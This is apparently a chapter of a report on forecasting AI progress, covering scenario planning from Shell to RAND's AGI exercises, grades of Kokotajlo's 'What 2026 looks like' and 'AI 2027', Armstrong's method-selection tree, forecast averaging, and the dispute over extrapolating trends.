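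Planners then combine the main uncertainties into a few contrasting futures. In France, Wack combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market, into four scenarios. Six uncertainties with two possible outcomes each would give 64, so planners have to choose. The five scenarios in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* include a slowdown in AI progress. That possibility is easy to forget, and a government that planned only for fast progress could spend heavily on a problem that never arose.

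The next step is to test each plan in each future. The table shows invented total costs in £ million, including the cost of leaving people without help.

| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scheme | 100 | 400 | 1,500 | 800 |
| Large scheme | 500 | 500 | 700 | 400 |
| Small scheme, ready to expand | 150 | 350 | 900 | 200 |

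A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the future that actually happens. If AI takes off, the small scheme costs 1,500 and the large one costs 700, so the small scheme's regret is 800. The expandable scheme's regret is never more than 200, and planners can work this out without knowing how likely each future is.

Probabilities still matter, but rough estimates are enough. Even if a slowdown were impossible, a take-off would have to be more than 43% likely for the large scheme to have a lower expected cost than the expandable one. Two forecasters who put the chance of a take-off at 5% and 30% can therefore agree on the expandable scheme, unless the first also thinks a slowdown is more than about 78% likely.

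Finally, planners list signs that would show which future is arriving and decide in advance how to respond. For the expandable scheme, the sign might be a certain rise in benefit claims from occupations that use AI heavily. The sign has to appear early enough for officials to act on it. If they need a year to be sure of the rise and another year to expand the scheme, help will arrive two years late.

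### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, used scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might begin and what would follow. Wack knew Kahn's approach and tried it at Shell's French company. Shell as a whole began experimenting with scenarios in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973. That October, war in the Middle East led to an oil embargo and a global recession. According to Shell (2013), its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

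Wack's own account supports only part of this story. In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers a group of scenarios in which oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their share of oil revenue. The crisis began about two years earlier.

A second group of scenarios assumed there would be enough oil, mainly to show managers how unlikely that was. One of them needed three "miracles": huge discoveries, producers willing to pump as much as customers wanted, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If four regions all had to succeed, and their chances were independent, the probability of the discoveries alone would be below 1%.

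Before Shell adopted scenarios, one of its studies of the year 2000 had already predicted that oil would become scarce and that prices would change abruptly. Later analysis attributed this to countries with ample reserves, such as Saudi Arabia, which had little reason to produce more oil because they could not usefully spend much more money. By 1973 Wack's team was certain a disruption would come and unsure only of its timing and size. This was a forecast, and the scenarios served largely to get managers to believe it.

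In the months after the 1972 presentations, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for the disruption. His team redesigned the scenarios and added two "phantom" ones, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

Later histories are also more cautious than the popular story. Harvard Business Review (2013) says that the planners had envisioned the crises of the 1970s "to some extent", and that the method was never really about prediction. The historian Madureira credits Wack, his colleague Ted Newland and James Akins with guessing what was coming. Akins was an American diplomat, so people could evidently see the danger without Shell's method. There is good evidence that Shell's planners expected roughly the right kind of crisis, but much less evidence that their scenarios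 improved the company's performance. Showing that would require comparing Shell with similar companies that did not use scenarios, over more than one crisis.

### How scenarios inflate probabilities

Consultants often recommend scenarios as a cure for overconfidence. They ask clients to "stretch their conceptions of the possible" and then write full stories about what could lead to each possible future, according to the psychologist Philip Tetlock in a passage quoted by Econlib (2006). Tetlock tried this with experts during his long study of political forecasting.

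The exercises created a new problem because imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name. The effect was stronger for experts than for non-specialists, and for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. When people judged several alternatives this way, their probabilities could add up to well over 100%, and adding detail made this worse.

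Suppose an analyst estimates the chances that AI progress will slow, continue or take off by 2030. The analyst then imagines specific stories, each with a different main cause so that only one can come true, and gives each a probability.

| Outcome | First estimate | Stories judged one at a time | Sum | Rescaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | 30% | Investors leave 15%, power runs short 12%, methods stop working 10%, new laws 8% | 45% | 36% |
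| Progress continues | 55% | Old trend holds 55% | 55% | 44% |
| Progress takes off | 15% | AI automates research 10%, new training method 8%, much cheaper chips 7% | 25% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | | 125% | 100% |

Each story sounds reasonable, but their probabilities add up to 125%. Rescaling them to total 100% still leaves the estimates distorted. The analyst has learned nothing new, yet the chance of a take-off has risen from 15% to 20%, and the chance that the trend continues has fallen from 55% to 44% because there is only one story about it.

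When Tetlock pointed out this error, the experts who relied on one big theory tended to return to their first estimates. Those who drew on many ideas, who were usually the better forecasters, moved towards the relative probabilities from the exercise. There is limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of the better forecasters. But exercises about actual past conditions reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's old forecasts as better than they were.

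An organisation that wants both probabilities and scenarios should therefore collect the probabilities first. The Government Office for Science publishes scenarios without probabilities, which avoids printing figures that add up to more than 100%, but readers may still think the most memorable future is the most likely.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

Some writers use a single detailed story to predict what will happen. Scenario planning instead uses a set of stories, which can be useful even if most of them turn out wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published one of the best-known single-story predictions, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, and continued year by year. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it.

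A long story like this is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) found 35 predictions in it for 2022 to 2024. If each had been 90% likely and they were independent, the chance of all 35 coming true would have been 2.5%. The grades were:

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

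That is impressive for a story published more than a year before ChatGPT. It correctly predicted that companies would earn enough in 2023 to recoup their training costs. For 2025, it predicted that attention would shift from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer, which is roughly what happened with reasoning models and agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the post "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years", though the blog's writer, Scott Alexander, also worked on Kokotajlo's next scenario.

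In the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says that he worked out the obvious next steps for the technology and was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He was too optimistic about how fast companies could build chip factories. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political territories, and now thinks he was probably wrong, though he is unsure how much propaganda there is. In his scenario, AI learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, which led to useful assistants. In reality, the AI system Cicero played it well in 2022, and companies later built assistants by training models on coding, mathematics and web research instead.

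The grades are only a rough guide to his skill. The grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition, and the list mixes vague predictions such as "The hype is building" with specific ones such as a figure for the largest training run. The grader also praised the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier points out that companies did train some. The average score was much higher than Isaac Asimov's, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

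A bigger problem is that people are discussing this story because it turned out well. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, the best would probably look impressive even if none had much skill. Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a story from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate, which is a fair challenge. But measuring skill would require scoring many stories from that year, including the forgotten ones.

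### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

Kokotajlo's second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They have graded the scenario themselves by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the story. A pace of 0.5 means progress is half as fast as in the story.

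In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that overall progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In August it raised this to between 70% and 90%. An event that the scenario puts in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published, would take 23 months at 90% of the pace and 30 months at 70%, which moves it to March or October 2027. The end of the scenario would move from December 2027 to between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

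This calculation summarizes the pace in one number, but the individual results vary widely. The story predicted that the best score on a coding test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, so the actual gain was 19% of the predicted one. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the story at the end of 2025. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion that the story gave the largest company.

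The overall figure therefore depends on how the graders combine the results. In the first grading, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The August grading left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise from 65%. The result for a single measurement can also depend on which version of the forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a central path in the group's original model, but at 66% of the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

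Measuring pace also misses events that differ from the scenario in ways other than speed. In the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this does not seem to have happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain also leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the real gap between the top American companies at the end of 2025 was closer to zero to two months. These differences could change how the story ends without slowing it down.

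A pace below 100% can be consistent with good forecasting. According to Todd, the story described the single path its writers thought most likely, not one with even odds of events moving faster or slower. Delays can last for decades, while progress can only be so much faster than expected, so good forecasters might well expect reality to lag behind such a story.

The score is still useful evidence that the group's picture of 2025 and early 2026 was roughly right. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because most of the story's dramatic events depend on AI speeding up its own development, which had barely begun during the graded period. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was, surprisingly, five months ahead of the story. This result changed their forecasts far more than the 70% to 90% score had.

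### Rehearsing the day after

RAND has turned scenarios into exercises that officials can take part in. Each of its "Day After AGI" exercises presents an urgent crisis that is also a sign of much larger changes to come (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). A person playing the National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing what the crisis means and how to respond. In one exercise, participants act as the senior US security committee and recommend a response for the government (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

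RAND ran 52 two-hour sessions in roughly the first year, according to Rich Girven, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total number of sessions in the hundreds. Governments elsewhere have held similar events. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day scenario exercise with the think tank CIGI, which published the results as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

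Scenario exercises produce lists of things to prepare instead of probabilities. After an exercise about AI and biological threats, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed better disease surveillance, closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and written plans for using both in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. A forecast of a 5% chance of such a crisis by 2030 would not reveal that officials lack a plan for it. But what players wanted during a game is only weak evidence of what would help in a real crisis, because the game's designers chose what would go wrong.

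### Triggers, and the trouble with vivid futures

Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for AGI even if they consider it unlikely, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. They say safety measures should keep pace with what AI can do, help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, and investment in innovation should continue regardless of forecasts. They also want governments to agree in advance which developments should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

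These triggers are sensible but hard to observe. For much of 2026, METR's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours, less than half a working week, so its tests could not have shown whether AI had reached the first trigger. The companies are best placed to observe the second, and Sarma and colleagues expect some to be reluctant to share the figures. Governments would also have to respond quickly, because if time horizons double every 3.6 months, AI will be able to do tasks ten times as long within a year of setting off the trigger.

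The main objection to dramatic scenarios is that they take attention away from likelier ones. RAND's nine scenarios are all crises, so an official who works through only those gets no practice at handling a plateau, such as deciding what to do with half-built data centres after investors lose interest. Sarma and colleagues reply that planners already focus too much on comfortable futures, and that preparing for hard cases often helps in easier ones. A partial remedy is to include a "surprise-free" scenario, as Wack did at Shell. He thought such futures rarely arrived, but he included one because managers needed to recognise their own expectations in it.

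An unlikely future can deserve more preparation than a likely one, but whether it does depends on its actual probability. Suppose one plan would prevent a £10 billion loss in a crisis with a 2% chance, and another would prevent a £500 million loss in an ordinary slowdown with a 60% chance. The expected savings are £200 million and £300 million, so the slowdown plan should come first. If a gripping scenario exercise makes officials think the crisis has a 5% chance, they will put the crisis plan's expected saving at £500 million and choose the wrong plan.

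## Which method suits which question?

A government weighing a 2% chance of a crisis against a 60% chance of a slowdown needs a way to estimate those probabilities, and no single method gives good estimates for every kind of question. The table pairs each kind of question with a method to start from and another to check it. The pairings are judgements based on how the methods have performed so far, and nobody has tested them as a set.

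| Kind of question | Start from | Check with | Typical failure | Sign that the method no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric: what value on a given date? | The recent trend, or a scaling law for a planned training run | A second test of the same ability, and the median of informed forecasters | A range that ignores doubt about the growth rate | Models nearly max out the test, or several results in a row miss on the same side |
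| Threshold: when will it pass a level? | The trend, at several possible growth rates | The inputs that growth would need, such as power and chips | A single date from a single rate | New results fit none of the rates |
| Event: will it happen by a date? | Base rates from several reference classes | People who follow the field, and progress on easier versions of the task | A base rate from years when conditions were different | AI starts to succeed at the easier versions |
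| Feedback: how fast will AI improve itself? | A simple simulation, run over wide ranges of inputs | Measurements of how much AI already speeds up research | One guessed input settles the answer | A measured speed-up that the model had made very unlikely |
| Planning: what should we prepare for? | Several scenarios, with each plan tested in each | Rough probabilities, collected before anyone writes the scenarios | Taking the most vivid story for the most likely | Events fit none of the scenarios |

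For questions about a metric, the trend comes first because few people beat it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters outperformed a rule that extended the trend. The check should use a different test where possible. Sarma and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Developers can train for a popular test, and its scores then rise faster than the ability the test is meant to measure.

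Questions about when a trend will cross a threshold need forecasts at several growth rates, because a modest error in the rate becomes a large error in the date. Examining the inputs behind a trend reveals obstacles that extrapolating the curve misses. For example, engineers already knew that faster processors ran too hot when the chip industry's roadmap still projected speeds of 20 GHz.

One-off events have no trend to extend, so forecasters start from similar past cases. In *Selecting Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) retells how Daniel Kahneman's team expected to take 18 to 30 months to prepare a new course for Israeli schools. Kahneman asked a member with experience of such projects how the others had gone. About 40% of the teams had given up and the rest had all taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's own team went on to take eight. Base rates mislead when the past cases come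 from different conditions, as they did for the forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026. The best available warning was AI's rapid progress on FrontierMath, an easier kind of mathematics.

For questions about feedback, forecasters start with a simulation because no other method represents research that speeds itself up. They can find which input determines the answer by trying absurd values, as titotal did with the *AI 2027* timeline model. If a measurement falls in a range to which a model assigned almost no probability, as METR's estimate for Anthropic did, the model's equations may be wrong.

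Scenarios suit planning questions because planners start from the decision they have to make. Rough probabilities help rule out plans that would succeed only in very unlikely futures. Sarma and colleagues think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any action would change that chance. They recommend conditional questions, such as how the chance would differ under two investment policies.

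### Armstrong's selection tree

J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, reviewed published comparisons of methods and turned the results into a decision tree. At the first fork, a forecaster who lacks enough objective data uses some form of judgement. Otherwise, the choice among quantitative methods depends mainly on how well people understand what drives the quantity and whether they expect large changes. Every branch ends with advice to combine methods if more than one gives a useful forecast.

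Armstrong found little research on how much data is enough. In one experiment, 77 people and two formulas predicted how long groups would take to assemble a construction toy. People were more accurate than the formulas when they had seen two or four earlier attempts, about as accurate with six, and less accurate with eight.

A data series on leading AI models usually has about a dozen results, which is enough by that standard, although the learning curve for a toy is probably much more regular. But after a change of trend, only the results since the change describe the new rate. METR's estimate of the faster pace of 2024 used six models, which is about the number at which people and formulas did equally well. Judgement is therefore most useful just after a suspected break, and less so as new results arrive.

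When people understand the causes, causal models forecast better than trend lines, especially over long periods. Armstrong cites a review in which causal models were more accurate in 58 medium- and longer-range comparisons and less accurate in 20. In forecasts of US air travel five years ahead, analysts at the aviation regulator were off by 42% on average and a causal model by 6%, though there were only two forecasts at that range.

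This is weaker support for simulations of AI research, even though large changes are likely there. Armstrong calls air travel "an ideal situation", with ample data and good prior knowledge. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI research, where plausible values for how much progress research effort produces range from 0.4 to 3.6. When knowledge of causes is that poor and the data are a series of measurements, the tree leads to extrapolation, which suits forecasts of next year's time horizon. A question about feedback still needs a simulation, but simulations of AI research lack the evidence that supports causal models in other fields.

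The tree also covers conflicts between a few decision makers, such as two governments responding to each other's AI programmes. Armstrong recommends role playing for these, and reports that it is more accurate than expert forecasts when there are two parties.

### Rare events

Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give six reasons why probabilities for rare events are unreliable. Similar past cases may be too few, or conditions may have changed since they occurred. The statistical model may be wrong. For example, under the bell curve that many financial models assume, the stock market crash of October 1987 was a fall of 20 standard deviations, which should practically never happen. Forecasters may also be mistaken about causes, rely on whatever comes easily to mind, or consider the problem in only one way.

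One paper examined eight approaches and found weaknesses in all of them. Prediction markets react quickly to news, but somebody has to think of an event before anyone can trade on it. In the Delphi method, experts forecast anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. Delphi beat a plain average of separate forecasts in 12 of 16 studies. Most organisers pass on only the numbers, not the reasons behind them. In one experiment, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but their changes tended to reduce the error.

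Scenario planning can simply reproduce what participants already believe. Goodwin and Wright describe running an exercise for the mortgage business of a large European bank a few months before the American sub-prime crisis. The directors showed no awareness of anything that might cause such a crisis, and the bank was considering more sub-prime lending.

Breaking a rare event into steps can help, because some of the steps are common enough to have base rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident within five years, a 10% chance that governments would respond by agreeing to halt training, and a 50% chance that companies would then comply. The chance of a halt by this route is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1%. A halt could also happen in ways nobody has listed, so a full estimate would be higher.

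Some events will surprise everyone, so Goodwin and Wright recommend protection that doesn't require identifying them in advance. A plan is safer if the organisation can scale it up or down, spread its risk and insure it. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, also suggest ways to improve scenarios. In one, planners imagine a result far better or worse than the usual range, then work backwards to find events that could plausibly cause it.

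### When averaging helps

In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong (2001) collected 30 comparisons in which researchers averaged several forecasts with equal weights. The combined forecast's error was on average 12.5% smaller than a typical single forecast's, with reductions ranging from 3% to 24%. The combined forecast only sometimes beat the best individual one, but forecasters rarely know beforehand which one will be best.

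Averaging forecasts from different methods reduces error more than averaging forecasts of the same kind. For company earnings, averaging two sets of analysts' forecasts cut the error by 0.6%, averaging two extrapolations cut it by 2.1%, and averaging one of each cut it by 5.2%. In a study of attendance at performing-arts events, managers' forecasts were off by 34.8%, a statistical model's by 31.2%, and the average of the two forecasts by 28.9%.

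*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that a simple average of forecasts is hard to beat, even with weighting schemes that should do better in theory. One explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from past data, which introduces errors. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight average came third for yearly series. Averaging also offers some protection when a trend breaks, because some methods adapt to the break faster than others.

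Averaging two forecasts cancels some of their error only if one is too high and the other too low. If the forecasts are 100 and 150 and the outcome is 120, they miss by 20 and 30, but their average misses by only 5. The two trend forecasts for FrontierMath, 55% and 89%, were both below the actual 94%, so averaging them would have cancelled nothing. Their average of 72% would have been 22 points too low, the same as the mean of their separate errors.

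Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. For AGI, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement of independent methods strengthens the signal, but these methods are only partly independent, since survey respondents, traders and modellers all saw the same AI systems released. Averaging their dates is still sensible, as long as nobody treats the agreement as three separate confirmations.

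### A threshold question worked through

Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, and a forecaster wants to know whether it will have reached a certain level a year from now. The numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster gives a 70% chance that the rate continues, 15% that it slows to one doubling every eight months, and 15% that it speeds up to one every two months. Random shocks also accumulate over the year, with a standard deviation of one doubling.

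| Growth rate | Chance of this rate | Expected doublings in a year | Chance of at least three doublings | Adds to the total | Chance of at least five doublings | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower (every 8 months) | 15% | 1.5 | 7% | 1.0% | 0.02% | 0.0% |
| Unchanged (every 4 months) | 70% | 3 | 50% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Faster (every 2 months) | 15% | 6 | 99.9% | 15.0% | 84% | 12.6% |
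| Total | 100% | | | 51% | | 14% |

Each "adds to the total" figure is the chance of the rate multiplied by the chance of reaching the target at that rate. For example, 15% × 84% = 12.6%.

A forecaster who ignored possible breaks would give the nearer target a 50% chance and the farther target 2.3%. Allowing for breaks raises the first estimate only to 51%, but raises the second to 14%. Almost nine-tenths of that 14% comes from the faster rate.

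The answer for three doublings is this stable partly because the example makes a slowdown and a speed-up equally likely, so their effects nearly cancel. The chance of three doublings would be 37% if the whole 30% went to the slowdown and 65% if it all went to the speed-up. For five doublings, the same change would raise the chance from 1.6% to 27%. It therefore makes sense to focus on measuring the current rate for a near target and on estimating the chance of a speed-up for a distant one, though base rates from other technologies are only a rough guide to that chance.

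The forecaster also has to average the probabilities rather than the growth rates. The three rates, weighted by their probabilities, average 3.2 doublings a year. A single forecast centred on that average, with the same random shocks, puts the chance of five doublings at only 3.8%, about a quarter of the correct figure. A published median has the same drawback, because it doesn't show the small chance of a very different rate.

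Early results can change a distant forecast a lot. Suppose the measure doubles twice in the first four months, when the old rate implied one doubling. That is the result expected at the faster rate, and it is about 4.5 times as likely at that rate as at the old one. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the faster rate rises from 15% to 48%, and the chance of five doublings within the year rises from 14% to about 48%. The chance of a break is hard to estimate in advance, but a forecaster who gave it some weight can correct the estimate quickly.

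### The dispute over extrapolation

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which level matters. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accepts that steady lines often continue for another year or two. But it argues that people usually want to know what will happen when the line reaches a given height. It adds that nobody can tell in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill, or to an AI that could kill everyone. The book therefore does not extrapolate lines to predict exact dates.

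This is a strong objection to forecasts based on pretraining loss, since nobody foresaw the loss at which OpenAI's models would start solving open mathematical problems. The objection is weaker for measures closer to practical work. Employers can already make some sense of a time horizon of eight hours, and researchers can test what models with that horizon do in real offices. But they can only test levels that some model has reached, and the most important questions are about levels far above those.

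Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, objects to extrapolation for a different reason, that it anchors people on what AI can do now. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could only do tasks whose rules a programmer could write out. Deep learning then removed that limit. In 2016 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do, and it did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Someone who extrapolated from the table would have predicted improvements in the abilities it listed and missed these four.

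Erdil mainly criticizes Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect 20% of US work, measured by wages, and automation is profitable for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. A productivity gain of 17.6% on that 4.6% raises output by about 0.8%. The calculation holds the 20% fixed for a decade. If AI came to affect 60% of work and nothing else changed, the result would be 2.4%. The ten years are not over, so the forecast could still prove right, but the fixed 20% is its weakest assumption.

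For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain. Training runs already use more than the roughly 10^24 operations that a brain performs by the age of 30, so AI must need better algorithms. Evolution found the brain's algorithms with at most 10^45 operations, a limit Erdil takes from physics. People have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. If each further tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps, which gives a roughly 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is well above 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

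That calculation is less grounded than it looks, because 10^45 is only an upper limit on how hard the search could be, and there is no evidence that the chances are spread evenly below it. With a limit of 10^36, the same reasoning from 10^30 would give 50%. Still, the calculation makes the possibility of human-level AI by 2030 hard to dismiss, which a list of AI's abilities in 2016 would not have done.

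Defenders of extrapolation reply that theory has the worse record. Dan Luu reviewed predictions by Ray Kurzweil and other futurists in 2022, and his *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* describes them as generally wrong in both results and reasoning. In an exchange in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one participant calls the record of extending fitted curves "pretty shaky", while the other calls it pretty good and cites Moore's law, US GDP and solar power.

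Kurzweil's 1999 forecast shows how hard it is to score first-principles reasoning against trend extrapolation. He estimated the brain's computing power from theory, extended Moore's law until computers matched it, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Erdil counts this as reasoning from first principles, but half of it is a trend line. The forecast also assumes that enough computing power brings human-level ability, and this is the part that can fail without warning.

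Theoretical arguments that a trend must soon flatten have a poor record too. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks some of the worst forecasts of this kind, putting the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons first and the official projections of solar power second. The ranking is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who also called continued exponential growth plausible. It also includes only forecasts of plateaus that did not happen. Other forecasts missed real plateaus, predicting 20 GHz processors, fleets of supersonic airliners and 1,000 gigawatts of American nuclear power.

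Both sides argue from examples they chose after seeing the results. A fair comparison would need trend forecasts and theoretical forecasts of the same AI questions, recorded in advance. Until someone collects them, the most useful rule is Erdil's, which is to extend the trend for tasks that AI already does with some competence and use theory for tasks it does very poorly or not at all. FrontierMath moved from the second group to the first in late 2024, when the best score rose from 2% to 24% in a month. Forecasters could have switched methods then, almost two years before AI solved a Millennium problem.
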